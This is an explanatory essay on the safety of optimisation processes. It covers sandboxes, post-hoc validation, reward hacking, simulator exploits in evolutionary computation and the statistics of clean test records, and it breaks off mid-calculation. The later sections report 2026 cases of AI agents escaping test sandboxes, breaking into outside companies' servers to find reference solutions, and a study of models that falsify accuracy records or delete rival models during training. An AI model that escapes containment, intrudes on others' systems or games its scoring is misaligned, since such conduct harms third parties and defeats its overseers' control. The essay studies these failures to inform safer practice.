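# The safety of optimisation processes deployed outside sandboxes and after-the-fact checks

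## How optimisation is isolated, checked and frozen before use

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge, or a bank that wants a better rule for granting loans, can define a score, have a computer try many candidates and keep the best one. In machine learning, a training algorithm likewise adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model scores well. Most such searches run in a closed environment, on a simulator or on stored data, and people examine the result and freeze it before anyone relies on it. Some searches run in the world, where a bad candidate can break something or hurt someone before anyone has examined it.

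### The process and its artefact

An *optimisation process* is a procedure that generates candidates or actions, scores them against an objective and moves towards higher scores. Its *artefact* is the fixed end result, such as a design, a program or a set of trained weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network does).

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accidents in machine learning with a fictional office-cleaning robot. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses the same robot, but has an evolutionary algorithm produce its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Such an algorithm might start with two hundred random controllers. It runs each one in a simulated office for a few simulated minutes and computes a fitness score, such as the number of messes removed. It discards the low scorers, copies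 the high scorers with small random changes (mutations) or splices two of them together, and repeats the round. When time runs out or the score passes a target, this optimisation process ends, and the engineers load its artefact, the best controller, onto a real robot.

The finished robot may clean well without being an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for systems that internally search through options and rank them by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The evolved controller may be similar, a set of reflexes that happened to score well, or it may contain a search of its own, such as a routine that compares several routes across the room before the robot moves. The paper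 calls a learned optimiser like this a *mesa-optimiser*. Its search continues to run after the engineers stop evolution and fix the controller's code.

The essay *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, draws a different distinction that is probably more useful for safety. In selection, the procedure can try any candidate, it gets direct feedback on each, and only the final output counts. In control, there is a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets one flight, every correction changes what remains possible, and full feedback arrives too late to use. Evolving a robot's controller in a simulator is selection, while driving the robot across a real office is control. The multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, has features of both. The machines never change and he can return to any of them, but the essay counts the problem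 as control because he pays for every pull. The essay offers no formal definition, and it concedes that natural selection blurs the distinction because it is a selection process that runs in the real world. Evolution on physical robots blurs it in the same way, since testing each candidate has real consequences.

### The standard sequence

Some optimisation needs no precautions. *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?*, a LessWrong post by StrivingForLegibility (2023), splits any optimisation into the process, the metric and the domain of candidates, and argues that people can run it safely when they understand all three well enough. Fitting a straight line to data points easily meets this standard, because every candidate is a line and no line does anything surprising. A bank can still do harm by lending according to the line, but a sandbox around the fitting would not have prevented that.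 By contrast, some neural networks can implement arbitrary programs, and nobody can prove in advance that the space of candidates contains no dangerous ones.

When engineers cannot reason about the candidates beforehand, they instead optimise in a sandbox, validate the artefact, freeze it, release it and monitor it. They then repeat the process for the next version.

A *sandbox* is a simulated or isolated environment where what a process does has no lasting effect outside. Early controllers drive into walls and ignore the dirt, but in a simulator each crash uses only a moment of computing time. Lehman's practical reasons for simulating are that evaluations on real hardware are slow, tedious and expensive, and risk damaging the robot and injuring people around it. The sandbox also protects against the designers' errors. Their first fitness function is usually wrong in some way, and in a simulation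 they can discover such mistakes repeatedly without doing damage.

*Post-hoc validation* checks the artefact after optimisation and before use, using a measure separate from the objective that drove the search. If a controller was selected from thousands for removing the most messes, its high count is weak evidence that the office gets clean, because the search would have favoured any trick that raised the count. Engineers learn more from a measure the search did not use, such as performance in new office layouts or a person's inspection of the carpet before and after. Lehman reports that work in evolutionary robotics does not always include this step. Experimenters may test a behaviour only in the situations in which it evolved, so the training set is also the test set.

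If a robot's controller is frozen after testing, the engineers' findings still apply when the robot is put to work, at least in situations like the tested ones. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for AI in aircraft from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA says designers can carry out the safety assurance of learned AI as part of design and validation, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to an FAA passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA therefore wants distinct assurance methods for the two. It also says that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI in general,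 so freezing a system makes assurance easier but is not enough on its own.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents the whole cycle for a chatbot, including a failure. To update GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, the company first trained it on examples of good responses. It then ran reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Validation came in several layers:

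- test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality
- sessions in which experienced staff simply talked to the model
- safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version

The release ran from 24 to 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th it was clear to OpenAI that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a *rollback*, the restoration of an earlier version, which took about a day. Before the release, the model had done well on the test sets and users in the A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers had found it slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The A/B test was already a deployment for the users in it. A small release limits how many people a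 mistake reaches, but it does not isolate the model from users as a sandbox would.

Designers repair what the checks missed by repeating the loop, and Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that this usually suffices for relatively simple systems. An advertising system with a broken feedback loop loses some revenue until someone replaces it. But each repetition costs money. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that changing a deployed model's weights requires training infrastructure, risks erasing old skills, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks with each update. *Memento-Skills* (2026) likewise gives cost and complexity as the reason most language-model agents run with fixed parameters.

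A *frozen system* is one in which neither the weights nor any stored state changes with use. Fixed weights alone are not enough. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes an external memory for AI agents, connected that memory to models whose weights never changed. After each simulated banking conversation, the agent wrote down a rule that it could look up in later conversations. When the agent also received the correct solution after each failure, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. A vendor's figures call for some caution, but the direction is hard to doubt, and a change that large means that testing the agent with an empty memory doesn't show how it will perform once it has stored rules.

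### What the sequence has to catch

A *proxy objective* is a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. For the cleaning robot, they might want an office that would satisfy someone who spent hours inspecting it. Nobody can make that judgement for every simulated run, so the score measures visible dirt or messes removed instead. Amodei and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a robot's success in ordinary use is proportional to the cleaning supplies it consumes. If the robot is rewarded for consumption, it may pour bleach down the drain, and consumption no longer tracks success. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Even prediction accuracy is a proxy. In Lehman's example, a credit-scoring model's accuracy on past borrowers does not account for the unequal harm of different mistakes or the legal and moral limits on how a lender may decide.

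*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy without achieving what it stands for. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. Lehman says nearly everyone in evolutionary computation has encountered this. In early attempts to evolve virtual creatures that walk, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims rewarded forward motion and got tall, rigid bodies that toppled forward. Other hacks exploit faults in the simulator. Experimenters usually respond by adding a term to the fitness function and running evolution again, and they often find another exploit. In a simulator, this wastes an afternoon. Experimenters tend to treat the failed versions as their own mistakes and seldom publish them, so the literature probably understates how common the problem is.

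*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the first distribution and $p^*$ for the second, and ask that a model often perform well on $p^*$ and detect when it is performing badly. Trained models tend not to detect this, and give wrong answers with high confidence. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap.

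One standard correction gives each training example $x$ the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that situations more common in use than in training count for more. Suppose one simulated office in a thousand contains a dog and half of the real ones do. About ten of 10,000 simulated runs will involve a dog, and each will get a weight of 500, so those ten runs will make up half of the estimate. If the simulator has no dogs, the correction cannot account for them at all. It also assumes that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, which Amodei and colleagues call a very strong and untestable assumption.

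Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards on all the training mazes, so testing on those mazes cannot show which goal the agent learned. A maze with blue doors and other red objects would show it. A large part of validation is choosing test situations that differ from training in ways that reveal the learned goal, and testers have to think of those differences first.

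Amodei and colleagues place these failures in a list of five accident problems, sorted by where the design went wrong. Two come from a wrong objective: *negative side effects*, as when the robot knocks over a vase because the direct path is faster and the score ignores vases, and *reward hacking*. *Scalable oversight* concerns an objective that is right but impractical to consult often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a lost phone, but it cannot ask everyone in the building about each item. The last two can arise even when the objective is correct. *Safe exploration* concerns a system that is still learning and must try new actions while keeping the chance of unacceptable harm below a set limit. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* concerns a system that has learned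 from the wrong data.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small grid-based games. Two ordinary learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but failed the games in which the reward differed from the intended behaviour. The paper treats this as expected, since neither algorithm has any means of dealing with that difference.

### Closed worlds, and three ways out of them

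Lehman's main point is that most of these problems rarely arise in evolutionary computation, because researchers build worlds where they cannot occur. A typical experiment puts a simulated wheeled robot in an enclosure with walls and perhaps a light switch. The enclosure contains no vase for the robot to break, and the robot cannot damage itself. Researchers rarely start experiments that would need expensive human judgement. Even when they move a controller to a physical robot, they usually simplify the real room to resemble the simulated one, run the trial once and supervise it in person.

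Researchers use sparse simulations because rich environments are hard to model and slow to simulate, and because breakable objects such as vases are irrelevant to most research questions. But the absence of accidents in these simulations is weak evidence of how the same methods would behave in a furnished office with people in it. Reward hacking is the exception among these safety problems, since it occurs even in the sparsest simulations. Lehman argues from knowledge of the field and offers no count of accidents, which would be hard to compile because researchers seldom publish reports of broken robots and failed fitness functions. He allows that the risk may still be minor in many domains.

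He describes three routes by which evolved artefacts reach the world. In the first, which includes the credit-scoring model, evolution fits a model to labelled records, and the model is then used in a decision pipeline. The credit-scoring model does not explore in the world, and its harm comes through decisions about who gets a loan.

The second route is transfer from simulation. Roboticists call the difference between the simulator and the world the *reality gap*. The simulator may have lacked some safety-critical case, or conditions may change after the transfer. Engineers often want to continue evolving the controller on the real machine to recover lost performance, but mutants of a safe controller are not necessarily safe. In some robotics domains most mutations produce degenerate behaviour, so a robot that walks acceptably may fall and damage itself on the next trial.

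In the third route, *embodied evolution*, the search runs on physical robots from the start. This avoids the mismatch between simulation and reality, but it means that even the very poor early controllers run on real hardware. The first draft of the fitness function also has to be good enough to do no harm, whereas in simulation it would have gone through many rounds of debugging before reaching a robot.

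Lehman doubts that safe exploration is possible without some human contribution, whether an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything unsafe, or an overseer who steps in during learning. He favours interactive evolution, in which people choose which candidates breed. People tire of this quickly, so researchers train a surrogate model to predict their choices, but the surrogate is another proxy. As a more modest step, he suggests adding deep holes and fragile objects to the standard simulated mazes, which currently exclude such hazards, so that researchers can start measuring how safely algorithms explore.

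### Four properties that usually travel together

In ordinary use, "training" and "deployment" each combine four separate properties: whether the parameters change, how serious mistakes are, whether the system is isolated, and whether the data are stable. In the textbook case, all four change together at release. Validation already breaks this pattern, because the parameters are fixed, as in deployment, but the system is isolated and mistakes do little harm, as in training. Other systems break it in more worrying ways.

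| System | Do parameters change? | Cost of a mistake | Isolated? | Stable data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning controller evolving in a simulator | Yes | Computing time | Yes | Mostly; designers choose the offices |
| Frozen chatbot in public use | No | Harm to users | No | No; users and topics change |
| Language model in training with live web access | Yes | Often small, but its requests reach real sites | No | No; the web changes |
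| Robot that learns on the job | Yes | Damage to robot, office or people | No | No |
| Fixed-weight agent with a growing memory, serving bank customers | Weights no, memory yes | Errors in a customer's account | No | No |

The entries are rough, and each column is a matter of degree. Even in the simulator the data are not perfectly stable, because a controller that learns to open doors starts to enter rooms that none of its ancestors reached. There are also unresolved objections to relying heavily on the distinction between training and deployment. Still, the columns show which protections a system lacks. The frozen chatbot no longer has isolation or stable data, but its developers can at least test the weights that users will get. The model with web access is formally in training, when mistakes are supposed to be harmless, but a harmful request it sends during a run reaches someone else's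 server before there is a finished model to validate. The robot that learns on the job has none of the four protections. The standard sequence has no obvious starting point for it, because it has no closed phase in which to fail safely and its controller keeps changing after it passes a test.

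## What a sandbox protects and what it hides

A sandbox protects the people who run an optimisation process in three ways. It contains the effects of the process, which is what makes it a sandbox. It lets them retry by resetting the environment and starting the next candidate from the same point. It also lets them watch what each candidate does before anything depends on it. These protections can occur separately, but a good simulator provides all three, so it's easy to assume that having one means having the others.

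### Losing one protection and keeping the rest

When researchers move from simulation to hardware, the first benefit of the sandbox they usually lose is the ability to retry without repairing anything. A walking robot in a fenced pen can't hurt anyone outside the fence, and its builders can film every step, but if it falls and breaks a leg, someone has to replace it.

Observation can fail even when nothing breaks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated creatures. In one of them, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall static towers, which scored well without moving. He then scored how high each creature raised the block that had started lowest, and some very tall creatures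 appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. They were actually falling over. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole that kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung up into the air. Krcah could have seen this at any time by watching the simulation, but not from the scores alone.

Even inside a closed computer, one attempt can also affect later ones. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, and in some experiments it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. Nothing outside the experiment was harmed, but a reset only works if it restores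 everything a candidate can change, which here included the answer files.

GenProg's candidates were real programs that acted on real files, whereas Krcah's creatures existed only as numbers in a physics simulation. Both count as sandboxed, but for different reasons. A simulated creature can't break a real object because everything it acts on is simulated. A program in an isolated computer could do real damage if it got out, and only permissions and network rules keep it in, so its containment depends on whether the builders thought of every escape route.

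In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet from a sandbox that should have had no access to it, and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and it continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand. The queries were harmless (one asked for the capital of France), but the prompt alert would have done little to limit the harm from a more damaging action.

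### What evolution does to a simulator

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that toppled forward instead of walking. Their bodies were connected blocks, and small neural networks applied torque at the joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Some creatures somersaulted as they fell to travel further.

Taller creatures scored higher because they fell further. If a pole 10 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, averaging half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Doubling the pole's height doubles its score, so the search could keep improving the score with creatures that never took a step. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which used up the energy stored in its initial stance.

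The physics in that case was sound, and a real pole would also have fallen. In other experiments, the creatures moved in ways that only the simulator allowed. When Sims evolved swimmers, the simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which assumes that velocity stays constant during each short time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up in fast movement. For a mass on a spring, the method multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega \Delta t)^2$ at every step, where $\omega$ is the rate of oscillation and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Over a hundred steps, a slow oscillation with $\omega \Delta t = 0.01$ gains about 1%, while one ten times faster gains 170%. Evolution produced swimmers that twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the errors and swam at impossible speeds. Sims had to patch the simulator before realistic swimming could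 evolve.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem when they evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers fixed the problem by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

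In these cases the usual cycle of patching and rerunning worked well enough. It depends on letting bad candidates run, often for many generations, because an exploit has to succeed before anyone can notice it. The first repair may also fail, as Krcah's did. William Punch evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists and got a solution with every atom at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next search produced a solution that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

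The harm these exploits would do outside a simulator varies. A real version of the twitching swimmer would probably just stay where it was, and its builders would have wasted the training. A real version of the toppling creature would smash itself on every trial, and the optimiser would produce more like it because it scored well. Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment produced a more alarming exploit. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, with higher scores for less mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. On a real carrier, a single trial of that controller could have killed the pilot.

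Nobody knows how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. It can't be used to calculate a rate because it leaves out uneventful experiments and duller failures. They say such failures seldom reach the journals because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the failure usually has nothing to do with the research question, and convention favours reporting the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. They suggest surveying practitioners, but a survey would still rely on people's memories. The stories do show that experienced people, working with systems they built themselves, regularly fail to predict what will score well.

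### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

Running the search on the physical system might avoid the problem of simulator bugs. Adrian Thompson did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He evolved the connections so that the circuit would distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly.

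The circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of the particular chip Thompson had used. When he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, which should have made no difference, the circuit performed worse. The best explanation was subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that were not wired together. A human designer would not have thought of using this coupling, and probably would not have known how.

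In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and instead got a radio receiver, which picks up a signal from its surroundings. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) cites their work as an example of a real-world solution that a simulation could not have produced. A designer simulating the circuit would probably not have included the radio waves in the room.

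Designers normally treat a chip as a diagram of components and wires and ignore everything else. An optimisation process that scores a physical chip responds to whatever changes the score, whether or not it is in the diagram. A sandbox's builders may therefore cut every connection they know about and still leave others in place. I would not use two small circuits to make predictions about software on ordinary computers, though, because digital hardware is normally designed to suppress such stray effects, and neither circuit did any harm.

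Removing an ability can fail in much the same way. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that had learned to grasp a small box and move it around a table. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box. Instead, the search found another way for the arm to grasp it. The arm struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart, and the gripper then held it firmly.

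### The reality gap

Thompson's circuit fitted one real chip too closely, but more often a controller fits its simulator too closely and then performs badly in the real world because of the differences between the two, known as the reality gap. Barrington gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in simulation not to hit pedestrians but may still fail on real streets because the simulation left out some feature.

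Optimisation tends to widen the gap between simulated and real performance. A candidate's simulated score equals its real performance plus some error, which may be positive or negative. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many thousands of candidates favours both high performance and large positive errors, so the winner's score will usually overstate its real performance by more than an average candidate's score would. Sims's swimmers are an extreme case, in which nearly all of the score was error.

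One remedy is to add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller can't rely on readings more exact than real hardware provides. Another is to randomise the simulator by changing the friction, weight or motor strength in each trial. Suppose controller A walks 10 metres at the simulator's usual friction but only 2 metres at four other plausible settings, while controller B walks 7 metres at all five. A search that uses only the usual friction picks A. If the search uses all five settings equally often, A averages 3.6 metres and the search picks B, which is the safer choice for a real floor of unknown friction.

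Randomisation protects only against errors in the features that someone thought to vary. Varying the friction would not have stopped Sims's swimmers, because the fault lay in how the simulator calculated motion. It also would not have added a radio signal that the simulator left out. Too much variation can also worsen performance, since a controller that must cope with ice and deep sand may walk too cautiously on carpet.

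A third approach is to choose behaviours that are likely to transfer from the simulator to the real robot. Engineers test a few candidates on the robot, use the results to estimate where the simulator is trustworthy, and prefer candidates from those regions. Lehman compares this with the use of easily obtained proxy scores in general, because the simulator stands in for the world as a quick glance at a carpet stands in for a proper inspection. The tests on the real robot are the expensive part, and they take place outside the sandbox.

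A 2015 experiment by Antoine Cully and colleagues combined simulation and reality in a way that relied less on the simulator's accuracy. They wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage such as a broken leg. Before the damage, they evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation and kept the fastest for each pattern of foot use, measured by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The damaged robot then tried gaits from this collection on the real floor, using the results of each trial to choose the next. It found a workable gait in under two minutes. The simulator didn't have to predict which gait would suit a broken leg, as long as the collection contained one that did. The experiment is too old to tell us much about what current robots can do, but it shows how a long search in simulation, where falls do no damage, can leave only a short search for the real robot.

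### How isolated training is now

Much of the training of language models takes place on real computers with real tools, so it has the weaker kind of containment. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what can go wrong there before a model is released. They used reinforcement learning on programming problems, running each program the model wrote and rewarding the model according to the tests the program passed. They added a story to the model's standing instructions, for example that a developer would lose his chance of a better job if the recorded accuracy stayed low. They then checked whether the model's programs did anything harmful besides solving the problem, such as falsifying the accuracy record, deleting a rival model or filling up the disk.

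The researchers wrote 108 stories, 36 for each of three levels. Stories at the first level included an instruction to do the harmful thing, those at the second included a hint about a method, and those at the third included only background information. Each training run lasted at most 20 steps, and the researchers counted it as risky if harmful behaviour appeared even once. The table gives the percentage of risky runs for five of the eight models.

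| Model | Explicit instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 74.4% is the share of runs with at least one harmful attempt, not the share of attempts that were harmful. A full run has 20 steps and a batch size of 32, so it covers 640 attempts. Even if each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, about 47% of runs would contain at least one harmful attempt. A single attempt that deletes files may do enough damage to matter, so the measure isn't unreasonable, but it is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves.

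The distinction between levels is also unclear. In one story classed as background, the instructions include the line "maybe you should do something for the competitor company", which reads more like a hint. The models that reason before answering had low rates mainly because they focused on the programming problem and ignored the story. When the researchers put the background stories in a file that the model had to find, the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rose from 5.8% to 69.2%. But the file was called "important_msg", and the prompt told the model to consider all the information it found.

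The effect of training depended on the reward. In an experiment where the instructions asked the model to leak data, rewarding only correct code quickly reduced the share of harmful programs to a low level, though not to zero, because these small models tended to write harmful code instead of a solution and so failed the tests. Adding a reward for following the standing instructions raised the harmful share, because that reward gave its highest marks to programs that carried out the harmful instruction.

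Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They expect such behaviour to occur only sporadically in present practice because it needs particular conditions. The study is better evidence that harm can occur during training than of how common it is.

Several open-source projects that run programs during training use no sandbox at all. Some sandboxes allow access to the network and local files by default. Even a strict sandbox doesn't protect the training run itself, because a program can still use up the memory or storage that the run needs.

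Zhang and colleagues note that when training involves tools, developers may deliberately relax a sandbox's access restrictions so that the tools work. The reality gap is probably another reason to relax them. A model that will search the web for its users needs practice at searching, and a stored copy of the web contains only the pages that someone saved. A simulated website, like other simulators, has faults that a model can learn to exploit. Live access avoids these problems but removes containment, so most of the harm from a mistake falls on the owner of the real website.

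Testing creates a similar pressure. OpenAI explains in its technical report on a July 2026 incident that it tested models' hacking ability with certain safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could really do. This seemed acceptable because the environment was isolated. OpenAI also maintains that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the models' behaviour as unsafe. Confidence in the isolation had therefore led the company to remove another protection, and it concluded that security controls must be independent of each other.

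### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

These are the main publicly reported cases besides OpenAI's September training run. Several of the dates come from a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

- In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability, which Google disclosed in September.
- In May and June, OpenAI agents on ordinary data-gathering tasks tried to enter four university, public-data and government systems and obtained some non-public files from an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to a summary of New York Times reporting by Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*.
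- In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed five customer datasets.
- On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular.

*An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) describes the Hugging Face case as one of the first public examples of an AI system leaving its test environment and reaching a real outside system. Hugging Face's investigators believe that the agent was looking for reference solutions to the test instead of solving the assigned problem, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Like those solutions, the files GenProg deleted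 were used for scoring, but they belonged to the experimenters, whereas the agent broke into another company's servers.

OpenAI then repaired the setup, as Sims and Krcah had done. After the September escape, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient. A second failure after a first repair is normal in simulation, but OpenAI was repairing the sandbox itself, so each failed version let a model reach other people's systems.

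These cases are hard to turn into a rate. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports second-hand that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's three organisations in 141,000 runs suggest a far lower rate. The two figures are comparable only if the agents had similar tasks and internet access, and neither measures the rate in ordinary use.

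The public record is also incomplete, as it was for digital evolution, although companies have stronger reasons than embarrassment to keep quiet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" and said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of others. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 of those incidents public. No court has tested those allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the larger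 figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

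## What a check on the output can establish

Running a search in a sandbox does not show that the artefact it selects works. Once engineers take the artefact out of the sandbox, they can rely only on their checks, and how much those checks can establish depends on the kind of artefact. A short program with an exact score is close to the best case for checking.

### AlphaEvolve and readable programs

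AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines language models that write code with an evolutionary algorithm that selects which code to keep. The user supplies a plain-language description of the problem and an initial program, typically a naive one (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user usually also provides the evaluator, the code that scores each candidate (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

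*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, describes the following loop. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and sends them with prompts to the language models, which propose changes to the code. It compiles the changed programs, runs them through the evaluator and ranks them. Only high-ranking programs that also give correct results go back into the database, where they can become parents of later ones. To avoid settling on one early success, the system may run several separate populations or save the best program of each type, much as Cully's team kept the fastest gait for each pattern of foot use.

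Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule by which its data centres assign jobs to machines. When a machine has too little memory left for any waiting job, its idle processors go unused. Each candidate rule was a function that scored how well a job matched a machine, based on the processor capacity and memory that the job needed and the machine had free. The evaluator replayed recorded workloads in a simulator. Novikov and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) tested the winning function on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then put it into service. Measurements in the data centres agreed with the simulator. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

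Conditions favoured this check. Stranded capacity is easy to count, so the score was close to what Google wanted. The output was a few lines of code, which engineers could read before release and use to reason about how it would behave on unusual machines. The code also stayed fixed, so the function that ran was the one they had tested. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a solution produced by deep reinforcement learning partly because code is easier to interpret, debug and predict.

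In mathematics the check can be stronger still, because algebra can settle whether a proposed method for multiplying matrices works for all matrices. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists provably correct algorithms among AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system, built outside Google, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers could compare their results only with those Google reported, and could not rerun AlphaEvolve under the same conditions.

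The difficult part is writing the specification. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that subject experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People often don't know they have a constraint until a candidate solution breaks it. Lehman and colleagues give an optics example in which Christian Gagné's team evolved a lens system twice as good as two published designs that had looked optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

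Anyone who sees the drawing will reject that lens. Reading the code would also have exposed one of GenProg's repairs, from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs. The researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. The "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. In both cases the automatic score was wrong, but a person could see the fault at a glance. Nobody can see the faults in a neural network by looking at its many billions of weights, so testers mostly have to run it and count how often it fails.

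### What a clean record of trials shows

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean record would become surprising. If "surprising" means less than a 5% chance, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

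Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is $p \approx 3/n$.

Three million clean trials therefore put an upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The actual number could be lower, even zero, because the bound is the highest rate consistent with the trials, not an estimate of the true rate. A single failure among the three million trials would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, or nearly 1,600 failures in a billion uses.

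Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known use of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, its makers need

$$n \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

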